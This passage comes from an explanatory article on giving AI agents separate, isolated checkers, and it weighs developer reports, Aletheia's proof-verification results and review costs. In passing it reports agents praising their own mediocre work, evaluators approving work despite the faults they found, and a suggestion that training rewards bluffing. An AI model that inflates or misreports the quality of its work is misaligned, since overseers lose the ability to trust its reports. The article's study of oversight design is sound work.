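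A checker should therefore get the original request with its definitions, any decisions agreed later, the sources, the finished work, and a way to inspect the current state without changing it. Farrag's experiment showed how much the agreed decisions matter. The overseer can hold back the agent's reasoning until the checker has recorded a first judgement, as in linear sequential unmasking, and then release it so the checker can look for copying or deceit. *Models should verify each other*, a UT Austin course handout, recommends a similar division for code, in which the reviewer gets a fixed copy of the change and read-only access to the project, but not the first model's diagnosis.

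### What developers have measured

AI companies now recommend separate checkers, though mostly based on experience. Anthropic's guidance for Claude Code tells users to have a fresh session review a change against stated criteria, without seeing the reasoning behind the change. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* explains that the automatic grader has its own context so that the first agent's choices don't influence it. Both documents give a reason for the design but no measurement of its effect.

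An engineer at Anthropic gives a more detailed account of building such a system in early 2026. Agents confidently praised their own mediocre work, and using a separate evaluator did not remove the leniency on its own. Early versions of the evaluator found real faults, then justified approving the work anyway. The engineer found its grading reasonable only after several rounds of reading its logs and rewriting its instructions. The engineer concluded that making a separate evaluator sceptical is much easier than making an agent critical of its own work. This is one developer's judgement from a small number of projects.

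The figures that companies do report usually describe a whole system. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that its grader raised task success by up to 10 percentage points over a standard prompting loop. But the product also adds detailed criteria and repeated revision, either of which could improve the work without a separate context.

Aletheia's results also don't separate the effect of hiding the reasoning from that of the instructions or the revisions. Feng and colleagues observed that once they separated the finished answer from the reasoning and added suitable instructions, a model could recognise flaws it had missed while writing. They suggest that training may reward a model for bluffing, or that a long chain of reasoning may make a wrong answer seem better supported than it is. On 30 problems of Olympiad difficulty, Aletheia scored 93 per cent and beat the same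 underlying model working without this structure, even when that model used more computing.

The verifier's approval is more reliable on some problems than on others. Aletheia answered fewer than 60 per cent of a set of doctoral-level exercises, and more than 82 per cent of those answers were right. On the Erdős problems, the verifier passed 212 answers. Human graders could reach a definite verdict on 200 of them, and they found 137 (68.5 per cent) fundamentally flawed. The verifier may have been no worse at detecting errors in this second test. If an agent can solve only a few of 700 open problems, correct proofs are so rare that even a good verifier will pass more false proofs than true ones. False proofs of research problems may also be harder to spot, and the two tests used different versions of the model.

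A later test had better results. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of the agent on ten unpublished research problems. Both versions answered the same six and gave up on the rest. Experts accepted four of the first version's answers and five of the second's, one of them by a vote of five to two. Taking the better answer to each problem gave six solutions, but this required people who could tell which answer was better.

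Another model had checked the answers before the experts saw them. It rejected an answer to a seventh problem but passed or tried to repair all three answers that the experts later faulted. It was instructed to analyse each problem independently before evaluating the answer, but the answer was already in its context, so nothing ensured that the analysis was independent.

### What a fresh review costs

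Reviews take money and time. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a service in which several agents look for bugs in parallel and then verify their findings. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. In the engineer's experiment at Anthropic, a system with a planner and an evaluator cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent given the same request for a game-making program. The single agent's game did not respond to the controls, but the larger system's game was playable. The planner also made the project much more ambitious, so the evaluator accounts for only part of the extra cost and the improvement.

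A fresh checker also has to read everything again. In an example from *Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026), an agent wrote a one-page brief on electric-car charging stations, and a grader opened all six cited web pages to look for the quotations. Each draft went to a new grader, so this happened three times in a run of about 13 minutes. The graders rejected the first draft for a missing figure and an unsuitable source, and the second for citing a press release instead of a company's annual or quarterly report. All the quotations were genuine, and the faults were visible in the brief and its list of sources. Rereading the pages therefore found nothing new, though it was the only way to detect an invented quotation.

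False alarms take up the time of whoever has to investigate them. Anthropic warns that a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some even in sound work, and that fixing them all leads to needless code. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of reporting a possible fault as:

P(right) × saving − cost of checking − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct alarm saves two hours, checking any alarm takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another twenty. In the earlier invented example, 31 per cent of alarms were right when one claim in ten was false, so each alarm would save about 13 minutes on average. When only one claim in a hundred was false, 4 per cent of alarms were right, and each would waste nearly 25 minutes on average. At least about 21 per cent of a reviewer's alarms must be right for them to save time overall, before counting the review itself.

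Published figures don't give this percentage directly. Anthropic reports that its engineers mark fewer than 1 per cent of findings as incorrect, but an engineer can also ignore a bad finding without marking it. At OpenAI, authors changed their code after 53 per cent of the reviewer's comments on code written by people, and after 46 per cent of its comments on code generated entirely by the Codex agent. Some of the remaining comments may have been right but too minor to act on.

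Trębacz and colleagues found that a reviewer using a small fraction of the computing spent on writing the code still caught a large share of the serious faults that people had already confirmed. The result doesn't cover faults that nobody had found. Reducing the reviewer's computing also hurt its performance more on Codex's code than on code written by people. Codex and the reviewer are the same underlying model, so shared errors could explain this difference, but the two sets of code may also have differed in difficulty.

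A review helps less as the first agent improves. When the engineer at Anthropic moved from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, the evaluator became an unnecessary expense on tasks that the new model handled reliably alone, though it still caught missing features on harder ones. UT Austin's *Sequential subagents* gives a rule under which a review is worthwhile if the chance that it will find something new, multiplied by the loss from missing it, exceeds what the review costs. An easily reversed change may therefore not need a review, but a payment or an email to customers often will, and the review has to happen before the agent sends it.
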